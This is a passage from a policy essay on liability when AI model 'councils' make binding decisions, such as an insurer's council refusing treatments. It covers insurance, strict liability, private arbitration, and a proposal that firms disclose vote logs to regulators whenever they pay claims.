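The problem seems less serious for the health insurer than for a small firm that builds councils. The health insurer's council refuses treatments one at a time, and the insurer can stop the losses by switching the council off or sending a suspicious group of refusals to doctors. If it kept records, they would also help an insurance company estimate the risk. Insurance companies might refuse to cover a binding council at a price the firm can afford simply because they lack data. But the firm would still be asking patients to carry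 a risk that neither it nor any insurance company wants.

### What does a payment leave unanswered?

Laws that make the council's votes irrelevant to compensation remove one reason to investigate them. Under the EU directive, the injured patient could win without anyone learning why the council refused her. She would need to show that it overlooked the report on page 27, but she wouldn't need the 12 January entry about how the head of claims chose the models. If the insurer paid her quickly, it might never have to disclose the log.

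A later dispute between the firms might reveal more, but the public may not hear about it. OpenAI's agreement, for example, requires disputes with customers to go to binding arbitration, which is usually private.

A payment also doesn't show whether the firm deserves blame. A company can be strictly liable for a defect that careful testing missed, and it would be unfair to treat its payment as an admission of fault. It pays the same amount for the same injury as a company that never tested. If wrong refusals save a firm more than it pays out, its managers may even count the policy as a success.

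Lawmakers could keep the question of blame open by requiring a firm to send a regulator the vote log, including the entries about who set up the council, whenever it pays a claim. The rule should cover claims settled before trial, because a firm with something to hide would be most eager to pay those.
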